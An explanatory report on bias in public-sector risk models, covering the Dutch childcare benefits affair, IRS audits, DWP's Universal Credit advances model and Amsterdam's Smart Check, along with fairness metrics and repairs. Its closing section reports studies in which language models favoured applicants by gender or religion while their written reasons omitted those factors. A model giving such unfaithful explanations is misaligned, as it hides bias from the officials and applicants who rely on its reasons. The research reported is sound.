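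The Dutch national benefits office used a risk model to select applications for checking, and later reviewed how its staff had handled them. In a sample of 600 childcare benefit files, staff had asked 448 applicants for more information, and 221 of them replied incompletely or not at all. Staff sent a reminder to only 71 of those 221, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). When staff sent no reminder, the office went straight to reducing or stopping the benefit. A model trained on such outcomes would partly learn to recognise people who have trouble with official letters.

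Appeals correct only some of these labels. The Dutch office reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the roughly 93,000 applications that its model selected, but received only 3,700 formal objections. If Tool B's "not eligible" labels were wrong as often as the American food assistance refusals described earlier, about one in six would be false.

### Predicting the wrong thing

Even a perfectly accurate label can be a poor measure of what the agency cares about. In the American tax study, for example, the results for Black and non-Black taxpayers reversed when the researchers changed what their model predicted.

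The IRS does not collect data on race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. About 12% of Americans are Black, so the starting odds that a taxpayer is Black are 12 to 88. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black Americans as among others, the surname three times as common, and residence in that block group four times as common. Multiplying the starting odds by 2 × 3 × 4 gives odds of 288 to 88, or a probability of about 77%.

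This method assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true. The researchers therefore checked their estimates against the race that about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers had reported when registering to vote. The estimates were reasonably accurate, and other ways of estimating race gave similar results.

They then calculated the difference in audit rates in two ways. The first splits each tax return between the two groups, so a return with a 77% probability counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer's return and 0.23 of a non-Black taxpayer's. This gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers, a ratio of 2.9. It probably understates the gap, because it mixes some members of each group into the other. The second fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability that a taxpayer is Black. It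 gave a ratio of 4.7, which is probably too high, because people with the highest probabilities may also differ in other ways, such as income. The true ratio is likely between 2.9 and 4.7. The study covered about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, and the selection process did not use race.

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap, and most of the rest came from differences among EITC claimants. To find out why, the researchers trained two models on the random audits. One predicted how much a person had overclaimed in certain tax credits, and the other predicted the total tax they had failed to report. Each model then selected the same share of EITC claimants as the IRS had. The table uses the first, more cautious method of estimating the gap.

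| How claimants are selected | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Overclaimed credits often involve a child whom the taxpayer was not allowed to claim. The random audits found this error on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. One likely reason is that the rules can stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child. But the largest amounts of unreported tax come from people who hide business income, who are disproportionately non-Black.

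The IRS keeps the details of its selection process confidential, so the researchers could not change its target and observe the result. They base their explanation on the similarity between the first two rows of the table and on public documents stating that the main audit programme for the credit looks for people who are ineligible for credits. This evidence is fairly strong, but it does not rule out other causes.

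Targeting total underreported tax would also find more money, about 10,200 dollars per audited return instead of 6,000. But it is harder, because auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about 370 dollars, compared with 23 dollars for other EITC returns, and requires more experienced staff. The extra cost is small compared with the extra tax found, but the IRS might have to audit fewer people until it could hire more examiners.

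The housing agency should look just as closely at Tool B's target. If the label is "application refused", the tool learns to predict refusals, including those of eligible people who missed a deadline. If the label is "overpaid", it will most often flag households with irregular incomes, whose payments are hardest to calculate.

### Poorer data on some groups

The tax study also suggests that some of the disparity came from the quality of the data. If the IRS knew in advance who had overclaimed the most and audited those people, it would audit Black claimants 1.9 times as often as others. When the researchers' model predicted the overclaims instead, the ratio rose to 2.6, so the predictions widened the gap beyond the actual difference in overclaims.

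A possible reason is that records, such as those on child custody, are less informative about some families. When the records don't show clearly where a child lives, the model has to give similar scores to everyone in similar circumstances, so an honest father gets much the same score as a man who claims a child he doesn't live with. Elzayn and colleagues describe their evidence on this point as suggestive.

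Tool B could easily have this problem with refugees. A long-term resident may have years of tax returns and rent payments on file, while a refugee who arrived last spring has almost nothing. If past applicants were often refused for lack of documents, the tool may treat missing records as evidence that the person is ineligible.

### Why deleting a field is not enough

Deleting sensitive fields such as nationality or race, a common response to these problems, does not always prevent disparities. The IRS never had a field for race, but the disparity arose anyway because other facts about taxpayers were related to race.

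In the earlier example, suppose group A consists of citizens and group B of foreign nationals, and the agency deletes nationality from the records but keeps the date each person first registered with the government. If 80% of group B and 5% of group A registered within the past five years, then 8,000 of the 8,500 recent registrants are foreign nationals.

The labels still reflect the unequal scrutiny, so about 1% of recent registrants have a confirmed error, compared with about 0.6% of everyone else. A model without the nationality field will therefore give recent registrants higher scores. If the agency chooses its next 3,000 investigations from this group, about 94% of the people it investigates will be foreign nationals, up from 67% before it deleted the field.

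Some fields reveal more about people than they appear to. The Dutch student finance agency used an algorithm to check whether students were abusing grants for living away from home, and type of education was one of several risk factors. In November 2024 the country's data protection authority found the agency's use of the algorithm discriminatory, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. The housing agency cannot solve this problem by deleting every field related to nationality, because Tool B needs income, household size and rent to assess an application, and all three may be related to nationality.

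### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The best-known European case involves several of these problems at once. The Netherlands pays childcare benefit in advance and reclaims any excess later. Parents on low incomes can receive up to 96% of their childcare costs, so they have the most to repay if something goes wrong. From 2013 to 2019, the benefits office, then part of the tax authority, ran a risk model every month on applications for childcare and housing benefits.

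The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). It combined several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, into a score from 0 to 1. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The office's director said that lacking Dutch nationality raised the score but was never enough by itself to produce a high one. On a scorecard from May 2018, one value of this indicator was worth 8 points and the other minus 1. People whose nationality was missing or unknown also got 8 points, so the model apparently treated them as non-Dutch.

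Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see why the model had selected them. New applicants had to wait for their money until the check was over. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that, after a check, a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own share of the costs was enough for the office to stop the benefit and demand all of it back, and that officials could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. If such a parent had to repay more than 3,000 euros, the office assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let them pay in instalments.

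Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud, and many faced debts of tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke down. People with low incomes or an immigrant background were hit especially hard. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least 30,000 euros in compensation.

The office removed the nationality indicator in October 2018 because it no longer improved the predictions. But in one month of 2019, 21% of the people with the 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of other applicants. These figures come from *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an analysis the government sent to parliament in 2022. The model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which the office had included to determine how long the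 person had been in the country. Half of the childcare applicants selected over the years had held their number for two years or less, while the median for all recipients was 28 years. Nationality may have stopped improving the predictions because indicators like the number's age already contained much of the same information.

Income probably explains part of the difference too. Of the people with the 1,000 highest scores, 82% had a family income below 20,000 euros, compared with 7% of the rest. According to the government's analysis, people with low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk having to repay the most.

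The housing benefit version of the model checked whether the rent was divisible by 10, an indicator that the agency behind Tool B might well have come up with too. Presumably, a round number suggested that the applicant had not copied the amount from the lease. The rent was divisible by 10 in 42% of selected applications, but in only 6% of all applications. The idea is sensible, but someone who rents a room informally may really pay 400 euros a month. Of the people this version selected, 31% did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 7% of all recipients.

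The national ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the office had been disproportionately harsh. In July 2020 the data protection authority found that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for its handling of nationality data (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). A parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry found in 2024 that the office had not statistically corrected for bias, and that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma.

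But the benefits office's own study, published in December 2024, found no sign that officials treated people selected by the model more harshly than people selected in other ways. In the childcare sample, they sent reminders to 32% of those in the model's group who had not fully replied, compared with 7% in the comparison group. The study did not examine whether the model had selected the right people or whether the decisions were correct, and its comparison group for housing benefit turned out to be unsuitable. Still, only about 5,500 of the 80,000 people the model selected were recognised victims of the affair. Most victims probably came to the office's attention in other ways, such as investigations of entire childcare providers, in which staff also looked up parents' nationalities.

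The harsh rules therefore seem to have done more damage than the model. But the model helped determine who faced those rules, and it selected foreigners and poor people far more often than others. The Netherlands is still debating such systems. In May 2026, a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

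### Language models without agency training data

An agency can avoid training on its own files by using a general language model, but that model has biases of its own. During pretraining, it learns which words and ideas tend to occur together in a huge amount of text. A criminal group once brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The case became known as the "Bulgarian fraud". Dutch text from that period therefore probably mentions Bulgarians and benefit fraud together often, while few journalists would write about a Bulgarian family whose claim was correct. This resembles the problem of selective labels, except that journalists, not officials, choose the cases.

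A model that has learned this association might rate a borderline application as slightly more suspicious if the applicant has a Bulgarian name. Developers train their models further to prevent this, which probably removes the obvious cases, but a small shift in borderline cases is harder to notice. Deleting the nationality field also helps less than it would with a simpler model, because a language model can process the whole application. A letter may reveal the applicant's origins through a place of birth, a reference from a mosque or grammar typical of a second-language writer.

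The agency can also introduce bias through the past decisions that developers often include as examples in the model's instructions. Suppose they choose 12 incorrect claims at random from the 150 confirmed ones in the earlier example, and 12 supposedly correct claims from all the other files. On average, the incorrect examples will include four from group A and eight from group B, while the correct ones will include six from each. That makes 40% of group A's claims incorrect, compared with 57% of group B's. The model could pick up this pattern without any training on the agency's files.

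A system that searches old files for similar cases can have the same effect. If the application closest to a Bulgarian family's is one that an official wrongly refused ten years ago, the model may repeat the refusal and cite the old case as support. The agency can reduce this risk by using only examples that experts have recently checked and by keeping the mix of groups the same in the correct examples as in the incorrect ones.

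## Testing for biased outcomes and correcting them

Biased records are a reason to suspect a tool, but the agency has to compare the tool's results for different groups to find out whether it treats some people worse than others. The agency needs more than one comparison, because a tool can look fair on one and unfair on another.

### Four ways to compare two groups

Suppose a fifth of the housing agency's applicants are under 25, and only half of them are eligible, because the rules exclude most full-time students. Among older applicants 75% are eligible, which gives the usual 70% overall. Suppose also, to keep the numbers round, that an early version of Tool B recommends refusing 90% of ineligible applicants and 10% of eligible ones, whatever their age. An official checks every recommended refusal, or flag, and corrects four in five of the wrongful ones.

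| Comparison | How to calculate it | Aged 25 and over (1,000 people) | Under 25 (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of being flagged | Flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Precision of flags | Correctly flagged ÷ flagged | 225 of 300 (75%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Rate of wrongful flags | Eligible people flagged ÷ eligible people | 75 of 750 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
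| Rate of wrongful refusals | Eligible people refused after the check ÷ eligible people | 15 of 750 (2%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |

The last two rows suggest that the tool is fair, since eligible applicants run the same risk of being wrongly flagged at any age. The first row makes it look biased against young people, because it flags them far more often. The precision figures make it look biased against older people, because a quarter of the flags on them are wrong, compared with a tenth for the young.

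Nobody can remove this conflict by adjusting the tool. If b is the share of a group that is ineligible, c the share of ineligible people the tool flags, and w the rate of wrongful flags, then:

**precision = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × w)**

If c and w are the same for both groups, precision is higher in the group with the higher b, unless the tool never flags an eligible person or never flags an ineligible one.

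The agency could raise precision for older applicants to 90% by cutting their wrongful flags from 75 to 25. Only 3.3% of eligible older people would then be wrongly flagged, but 10% of eligible young people still would be. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved general versions of this result in 2016. Flagging both groups at the same rate would be worse. If the tool flagged 400 people in each group, at least 150 of the older ones would be eligible, because only 250 older applicants are ineligible.

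A more accurate tool reduces part of the conflict. If Tool B wrongly flagged only 1% of eligible people, precision would be about 97% for older applicants and 99% for young ones, a difference that hardly matters. The flag rates would still differ widely because the groups differ in eligibility.

### Which comparison matters for which use

For Tool A, a flag is a suggested service, so being flagged is an advantage. The people harmed are those who would have benefited from a service but never saw it suggested. These missed suggestions are the closest equivalent on a website to a wrongful refusal, and the agency should compare how often they occur in each group. It matters little if pensioners see more suggestions than students, provided both groups see the ones that suit them.

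When a flag leads to an investigation, the rate of wrongful flags matters most, because it measures how often honest people in each group have to prove their honesty. Precision instead measures whether the investigations are worth making.

The agency should compare how often each group is wrongly refused after the official's check, because that is the outcome that affects applicants. It should also compare what happened to the people wrongly refused. A 2% rate in both groups would not be equally harmful if the errors mostly led to late payments in one group and evictions in the other.

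Unfortunately, the flag rate and precision are the easiest to compare, because the agency can calculate both from cases it has already handled. The other two require it to know how many people in each group were eligible or honest, including those it never checked. When fraud is rare, nearly everyone is honest, so the agency can closely approximate the share of honest people wrongly flagged by dividing the number of wrongful flags by the number of people in the group.

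### The Universal Credit advances model

The DWP's model for benefit advances shows how these comparisons work in practice. An advance is a repayable payment for people waiting for their first Universal Credit money. After the department moved applications online, auditors found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

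The department used to make every claimant attend an appointment before it paid an advance. The model was trained on the outcomes of past requests and lets the department concentrate on the riskiest new ones. The department pauses payment of any request the model flags until a caseworker has reviewed it. Age is the only characteristic protected by British equality law that the model uses as an input. The National Audit Office explains that the model uses age because it can affect the size of the advance.

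For review, the department mixes the high-risk requests with control cases, a random sample of requests that the model scored as low-risk. The caseworker doesn't see the score or know whether the model made the referral. This guards against the extra suspicion that a visible flag can cause. The control cases also show how much fraud the model misses. But the caseworker still sees the claimant's details, so hiding the score doesn't reduce any bias the caseworker already has.

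DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that in the year to March 2025 caseworkers confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among requests the model flagged as in a random sample. It describes that sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If this meant half and half, the ratio could not exceed 2, because half the sample would be as risky as the flagged requests. The department presumably weighted the sample to match the normal mix of requests.

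Combining the ratio of 2.9 with the department's other figures gives a rough estimate of how many of the model's flags are right. The department estimates fraud and error at between zero and £60 million of the £800 million it paid in advances, or at most 7.5%. If a similar share of requests were fraudulent, at most about 22% of the flags (2.9 times 7.5%) would be right. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the department's estimate covers only advances that got past its checks. Still, most of the people the model flags are probably honest.

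The assessment compares groups' flag rates and precision as ratios. The last column of the table converts these ratios into numbers of wrongful flags, assuming that the model flags 100 of every 10,000 requests in each comparison group and that 20 of those flags are correct.

| Group | Compared with | Flag rate | Precision | Wrongful flags per 10,000 requests (80 in the comparison group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
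| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times | 127 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times | 112 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times | 248 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times | 183 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times | 79 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 times | 0.55 times | 33 |

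The model flags people aged 55 to 65 far more often, and those flags are correct far less often. The flag rate for people aged 66 and over was 49 times as high, but they made up only 0.1% of the data, so the department rightly advises caution about that figure.

The model's flags were about as precise for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, and the small difference could be due to chance. But if the model flags one group 2.27 times as often as another with the same precision, it also wrongly flags people in that group about 2.27 times as often. This is true whatever the real precision is, so it doesn't depend on the assumptions behind the table.

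The department counts the result for couples as a good outcome because both ratios are below 1, and its test checks whether the two ratios point in the same direction. That is a weak standard when one of them is 0.24. A flag on a couple is only about a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single person. In the table, couples get almost as many wrongful flags as single people, although the model catches only about a fifth as much confirmed fraud among them.

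### What the department could not test

British law lists nine protected characteristics, and the department tested only one of them, age. Claimants can answer questions about the others, but the department uses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant group responded. Too few of the claimants flagged as high-risk did so. The 70% rule has a sensible purpose, because people who answer may differ from people who don't, but it leaves the department with no figures for race, sex or disability.

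The assessment also states that nationality is not a protected characteristic, but section 9 of the Equality Act 2010 defines race as including nationality. The figure of 2.27 therefore concerns a protected characteristic, though a split between UK and non-UK nationals is too crude to show how the model treats any particular nationality.

The department could still test for bias where answers are missing by estimating race from names and addresses, as the American tax study did. It could also telephone a few thousand randomly chosen claimants, both flagged and not flagged, and ask them the equality questions. The figures from either method would be imperfect, but probably good enough to reveal a gap as large as the one for older claimants.

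### The department's defence and its critics

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model while retraining it. Its best argument is that without some way of selecting requests, it would have to ask everyone for evidence or let more fraud through. It also points out that a caseworker makes every decision, and that honest people whom the model flags get their money a median of one day later than people whom no fraud check has stopped.

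The department adds that fraudsters lie about who they are. If a criminal gang applied under the names of invented 60-year-olds, the model might learn to flag similar requests, including those from real 60-year-olds. A high flag rate would then not measure how honest older people are. This is a reasonable explanation of the disparity, but the real 60-year-olds would still have to find extra documents.

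The one-day median delay is only partly reassuring, because it doesn't show how long the slowest cases took and covers only requests that a caseworker approved. It would leave out anyone who gave up when asked for more evidence or whom a caseworker wrongly refused.

Critics had raised these problems for years. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told MPs that an early version discriminated against older people, disabled people and some nationalities, and the department admitted that its pilot "did not work very well at first". UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the department was already running weekly fairness checks because of signs of bias affecting older claimants. The 2024-25 figures show that those checks did not solve the problem.

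Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" while using the lack of data as an excuse. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, speaking to Trendall's sister publication, questioned whether the model was proportionate given its small savings.

The savings are small. In a letter to MPs, the department's top official said the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that caseworkers refused (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). That is roughly 2,300 refusals a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024-25. The department cannot say what the model costs, because it doesn't separate that from its other spending on data analysis.

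Schofield argues that the department's controls as a whole have indirectly prevented much more fraud, and they may well have. The estimated range for advances fraud fell from £20–85 million in 2021-22 to £0–60 million in 2024-25. But those ranges overlap, and Schofield acknowledges that the department has no random checking programme to measure advances fraud precisely. The evidence also does not show how much of any fall is due to the model.

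### What happened in 2026

In December 2025 the department published a transparency record for the model, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The department withheld 17 fields, including the amount of training data and how representative it is, saying that fraudsters could use the information. That is a good reason to keep secret which facts raise a score, but it is harder to see how knowing whether the training data was representative would help a fraudster.

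The department had promised an assessment of the model's effectiveness, which Trendall expected to include details of the retraining. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) addressed that assessment on July 10, and the Public Accounts Committee published it on September 3. Effectiveness alone cannot settle the dispute with the critics, because a retrained model might find four times as much fraud as a random sample and still flag people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as younger people. The retraining should count as a success only if wrongful flags in the worst-affected groups also fall.

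In August the IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model without further action. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that the department had shown it, partly through classified information, that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. This rules out the most direct form of discrimination. But the gap of 2.27 arose in a model that apparently never used nationality, so leaving that field out does not ensure fair results.

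An MP asked the department for, among other things, referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The department answered in October that no AI model refers claims directly for fraud investigation, but it gave no figures, according to the UK Parliament record. Researchers have since warned that the case-review model reported in November could put some claimants at a disadvantage, according to IBTimes UK.

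That model could affect many more people than the one for advances. According to an NAO press release, the review programme had checked 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million by March 2025, though it found errors in a smaller share of claims than expected. A review also demands more of the claimant than a check on an advance, because they have to send evidence and complete an interview. But the department already reviews some claims at random, and it could use those to compare wrongful flags between groups before the new model selects anyone.

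### When reviewers supply the yardstick

The department counts a flag as correct if a caseworker refused the advance. Equal precision therefore means that caseworkers refused flagged requests equally often in both groups, not necessarily that the flags were right equally often.

Suppose the model flags 100 requests from UK nationals and 100 from non-UK nationals. Among the UK nationals, 20 are fraudulent, and caseworkers refuse exactly those. Among the non-UK nationals, only 12 are fraudulent, but caseworkers refuse those and 8 honest people whose foreign documents they can't verify in time. A fairness table that counts refusals as fraud would show 20% precision for both groups, although true precision for non-UK nationals is 12%.

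The error could also go in the opposite direction if caseworkers were more lenient with one group. Nothing published shows that DWP's caseworkers are biased in either direction, but the department's test could not detect such bias, and hiding the model's score would not prevent it. The department also feeds review outcomes back into the model, so any wrongful refusals would become labels for the next version.

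The department could get a better measure by establishing reference decisions for a few hundred reviewed requests from each group, both refused and approved. Tracking appeals by group would also help, although many people never appeal the refusal of an urgent advance because the money would come too late.

Unequal precision can also mislead, because it can arise even when a model's scores are accurate and it applies the same standard to everyone. Suppose such a model flags everyone with at least a 20% risk of fraud. In one group, half of the flagged people have a 20% risk and half have an 80% risk, so precision is 50%. In another group, every flagged person has a 20% risk, so precision is 20%. This could partly explain the low precision for people aged 55 to 65. Checking calibration separately for each group would show whether the model overstates the risk for older people.

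### Repairs and what they cost

The right repair depends on the cause, so random audits usually have to come before other repairs. They are expensive when the problem is rare. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, 1,000 random audits will find about 20 frauds, only about two of them in a group that makes up a tenth of claimants. Estimating each group's fraud rate to within about half a percentage point would take around 3,000 audits per group. At 50 dollars each, auditing two groups would cost 300,000 dollars and put nearly 5,900 honest people through a check.

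Relabelling means having experts decide old cases again and correct the training records. The housing agency could start with the labels it has most reason to doubt, such as refusals of people who never answered a letter. If there were 2,000 such refusals, having two experts review each one would cost about 200,000 dollars. Some applicants will have moved or lost their papers, so nobody can establish the right answer in their cases. Deleting those cases is more honest than guessing, but it leaves the model with even fewer examples of people who struggle with letters.

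If the model predicts the wrong thing, correct labels won't help, and the agency has to change the target. In the American tax study, changing the target reversed the racial gap in audits but made each audit more expensive. For Tool B, the agency would replace "application refused" with "not eligible on full evidence", but it can only do this once experts have established the full evidence for enough cases.

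Reweighting is much cheaper, because it uses the existing records and changes how much each one counts in training. Suppose the records contain 1,000 claims from each of two groups, with 100 recorded errors in group A and 200 in group B. If the groups had the same error rate, each would have 150. The developers therefore count each error in group A as 1.5 errors and each error in group B as 0.75, and adjust the correct claims in the same way. The model then learns from data in which both groups have a 15% error rate.

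This correction works if the difference came entirely from unequal scrutiny. But if group B really makes more errors, perhaps because its members have more complicated incomes, the developers have taught the model something false. They can't determine which explanation is true from the records alone.

Separate thresholds work more directly. The agency might flag people under 55 when their score is above 40%, and older people only when it is above 60%. If a score of 60% for an older person corresponds to a 40% risk, this only corrects an error in the scores. If the scores were accurate for both groups, the agency would be checking one person and not another with the same risk because of their age. British law allows different treatment by age if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but it generally doesn't allow this justification for direct discrimination by race, which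 includes nationality. The agency would also need to know which group each applicant belongs to, and DWP mostly doesn't.

The simplest correction is to drop the model, and the cost depends on what replaces it. If DWP made the same number of checks at random, it would find about a third as much fraud in advances. Based on the published savings, that would cost at most about £1.1 million a year, ignoring any deterrent effect. Many people would consider this a reasonable price for removing a large disparity.

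But if the department used random checks instead, it would need 2.9 times as many to find as much fraud as it does now. People aged 55 to 65 would then face more checks than they do today, and so would non-UK nationals, even though the model flags them 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. A biased model can therefore still be better than random checks for the people it is biased against. That is a reason to try improving the model before scrapping it, provided the fraud it finds is worth pursuing.

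The statistical repairs would do little for refugees whose applications Tool B gets wrong because they have few records, since no weighting can supply a missing rental history. The agency would do better to ask them for other evidence, such as a letter from a reception centre, and to have an official decide their applications until a new test shows that the tool has improved. If refugees make 5,000 applications a year, the checks would cost at most 250,000 dollars, but the agency would have to make sure refugees didn't wait much longer than everyone else.

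### Amsterdam's welfare checks

Amsterdam used several of these safeguards together, but its model still failed. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported the failure in June 2025, after the city gave the journalists access to the model and its results.

Amsterdam's caseworkers used to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped that a model called Smart Check would let it investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with real problems. The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of past addresses. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided obvious substitutes such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual facts. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates still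 opposed the project because they objected to the suspicion behind it.

The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. In early tests it wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others, even though it had no field for nationality. The developers then reweighted the records, giving less weight to past errors by people with a non-Western background and more to errors by people with a Western background. On the old cases, the reweighted model was about equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

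In 2023 the city tried the model for three months on about 1,600 new applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications that needed investigating.

One likely reason is that the records came from people whom officials had already decided to investigate, while the pilot covered new applicants in general. Weights that balance the errors in one population may not balance them in another. Chance may also have contributed. If a model wrongly flagged 40 of 400 honest people in one group and 28 of 400 in another, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in eight even if both groups had the same risk of being wrongly flagged. Repeating the reweighting after each pilot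 could therefore mean adjusting for random differences.

The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about half a million euros. A longer pilot might have shown whether the new bias was real, but there was good reason to stop either way, because the model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations and had increased it. Amsterdam went back to letting caseworkers choose whom to investigate, and their choices can be biased too.

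## Choosing the explanation the decision needs

Amsterdam's developers chose a model whose scores people could trace to individual facts, but it was still biased. An explanation cannot make a tool accurate or fair, but it can help people find errors in particular cases. Its content should depend on who has to find those errors.

A refused applicant needs to know which facts and rule led to the refusal. She can then correct a mistake, argue that the agency misread the rule, or change something and apply again. The official who checks Tool B's recommendation needs to know where in the file each fact comes from, because nobody will spend an hour on each of 31,000 refusals a year. An auditor or a court needs to know whether the tool applies lawful criteria across thousands of cases, which requires records of its versions, inputs and outputs.

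The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists much the same three audiences. It also distinguishes explaining the outcome of one case from explaining the process behind the system. A family that has lost its support needs an explanation of the outcome, because reading that the tool passed a fairness test won't help it find a mistake in its own file.

Tool A needs only a one-line explanation, such as "suggested because you rent from a private landlord". A visitor who owns her home will see the mistake at once.

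### Five explanations of one refusal

Suppose a cleaner with two children applies for housing support. She earns 28,800 dollars a year, which is below the agency's limit of 30,000. Her brother stayed with her for a few months, and his payslips are among her papers. Tool B wrongly adds his 9,000 dollars to her household's income, gets a total of 37,800 and recommends refusal. What she would learn from an explanation depends on how the tool works.

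If Tool B is a simple scoring model, it adds up points for a few facts and recommends approval at 60 or more. The agency can show her the whole calculation.

| Fact | As the tool read it | Points | Correct value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | 37,800 | 15 | 28,800 | 40 |
| Rent as a share of income | 32% | 10 | 42% | 20 |
| Children | 2 | 15 | 2 | 15 |
| Years in the area | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
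| **Total** | | **50** | | **85** |

This explanation is complete, because the tool does nothing else. The cleaner can see that the income is wrong, and her lawyer can ask why years in the area should count if the law doesn't mention them.

The agency could also split the work in two. A language model reads the payslips, letters and lease and fills in a form with facts such as household size and income. Ordinary software then applies the written rules to the form. The agency can explain that the household income of 37,800 exceeds the limit of 30,000 and list the documents behind the figure. Nobody can say exactly why the language model counted the brother, but the cleaner only needs to see that it did.

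The weak point of this design is the form the model fills in. If the model extracts each fact correctly 99% of the time and an application needs ten facts, only about 90% of forms will be entirely right. Showing applicants the completed form before the decision would be an easy way to catch many of the errors.

When a model combines hundreds of facts in ways nobody can follow, developers often use feature attribution, which estimates how much each fact contributed to a score. Suppose such a model gives an average applicant a 70% chance of being eligible and the cleaner a 20% chance. To divide this 50-point gap between income and rent, the software replaces the average applicant's facts with hers, one at a time. If it starts with income, the score falls to 40%, and then to 20% when it replaces rent. If it starts with rent, the score falls to 60% and then to 20%. Income therefore accounts for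 30 points in one order and 40 in the other, or 35 on average, and rent accounts for the other 15. Statisticians call these averages Shapley values.

The cleaner would correctly learn that income counted most against her, but she might assume that the agency meant her own figure of 28,800. The method is more useful to an auditor, who can average the contributions over thousands of cases and check whether something like the age of a registration number has a large effect. The figures also depend on which applicants she is compared with. If they were also refused, her income might seem to matter very little.

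A fourth option is to rerun the tool with one fact changed and report what would have altered the result. Telling the cleaner "We would have approved your application if your household's income had been below 30,000 dollars" would probably help her most, because she knows she earns less than that. Anyone with access to the tool can rerun it to verify the statement.

However, there are usually many such statements to choose from. Under the points system above, the tool would also have recommended approval if her rent had been 1,260 dollars a month instead of 1,000. That statement is equally true but useless to someone who can barely pay her current rent. The agency should therefore decide in advance which facts to report first, such as those that applicants most often dispute.

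Finally, a language model can write the reasons itself, with citations to the file. It might write that the household's income exceeds the limit, according to the payslips on pages 4 to 9. An official who opens page 7 may notice the brother's name and catch the error. These reasons are easy to read and quick to check, but they may not be the ones that led to the recommendation.

### When written reasons differ from real ones

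A faithful explanation states what produced the output, while a plausible one only has to convince its reader. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies, according to *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026).

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a much older model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time, citing the candidates' ages, skills and traits but never their gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else unchanged, it still chose the woman 70% of the time, again without mentioning gender in its explanations.

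In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on decisions closer to those of a benefits agency. They gave seven models pairs of loan, job and university applications, with each pair differing in one respect. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one version of the applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

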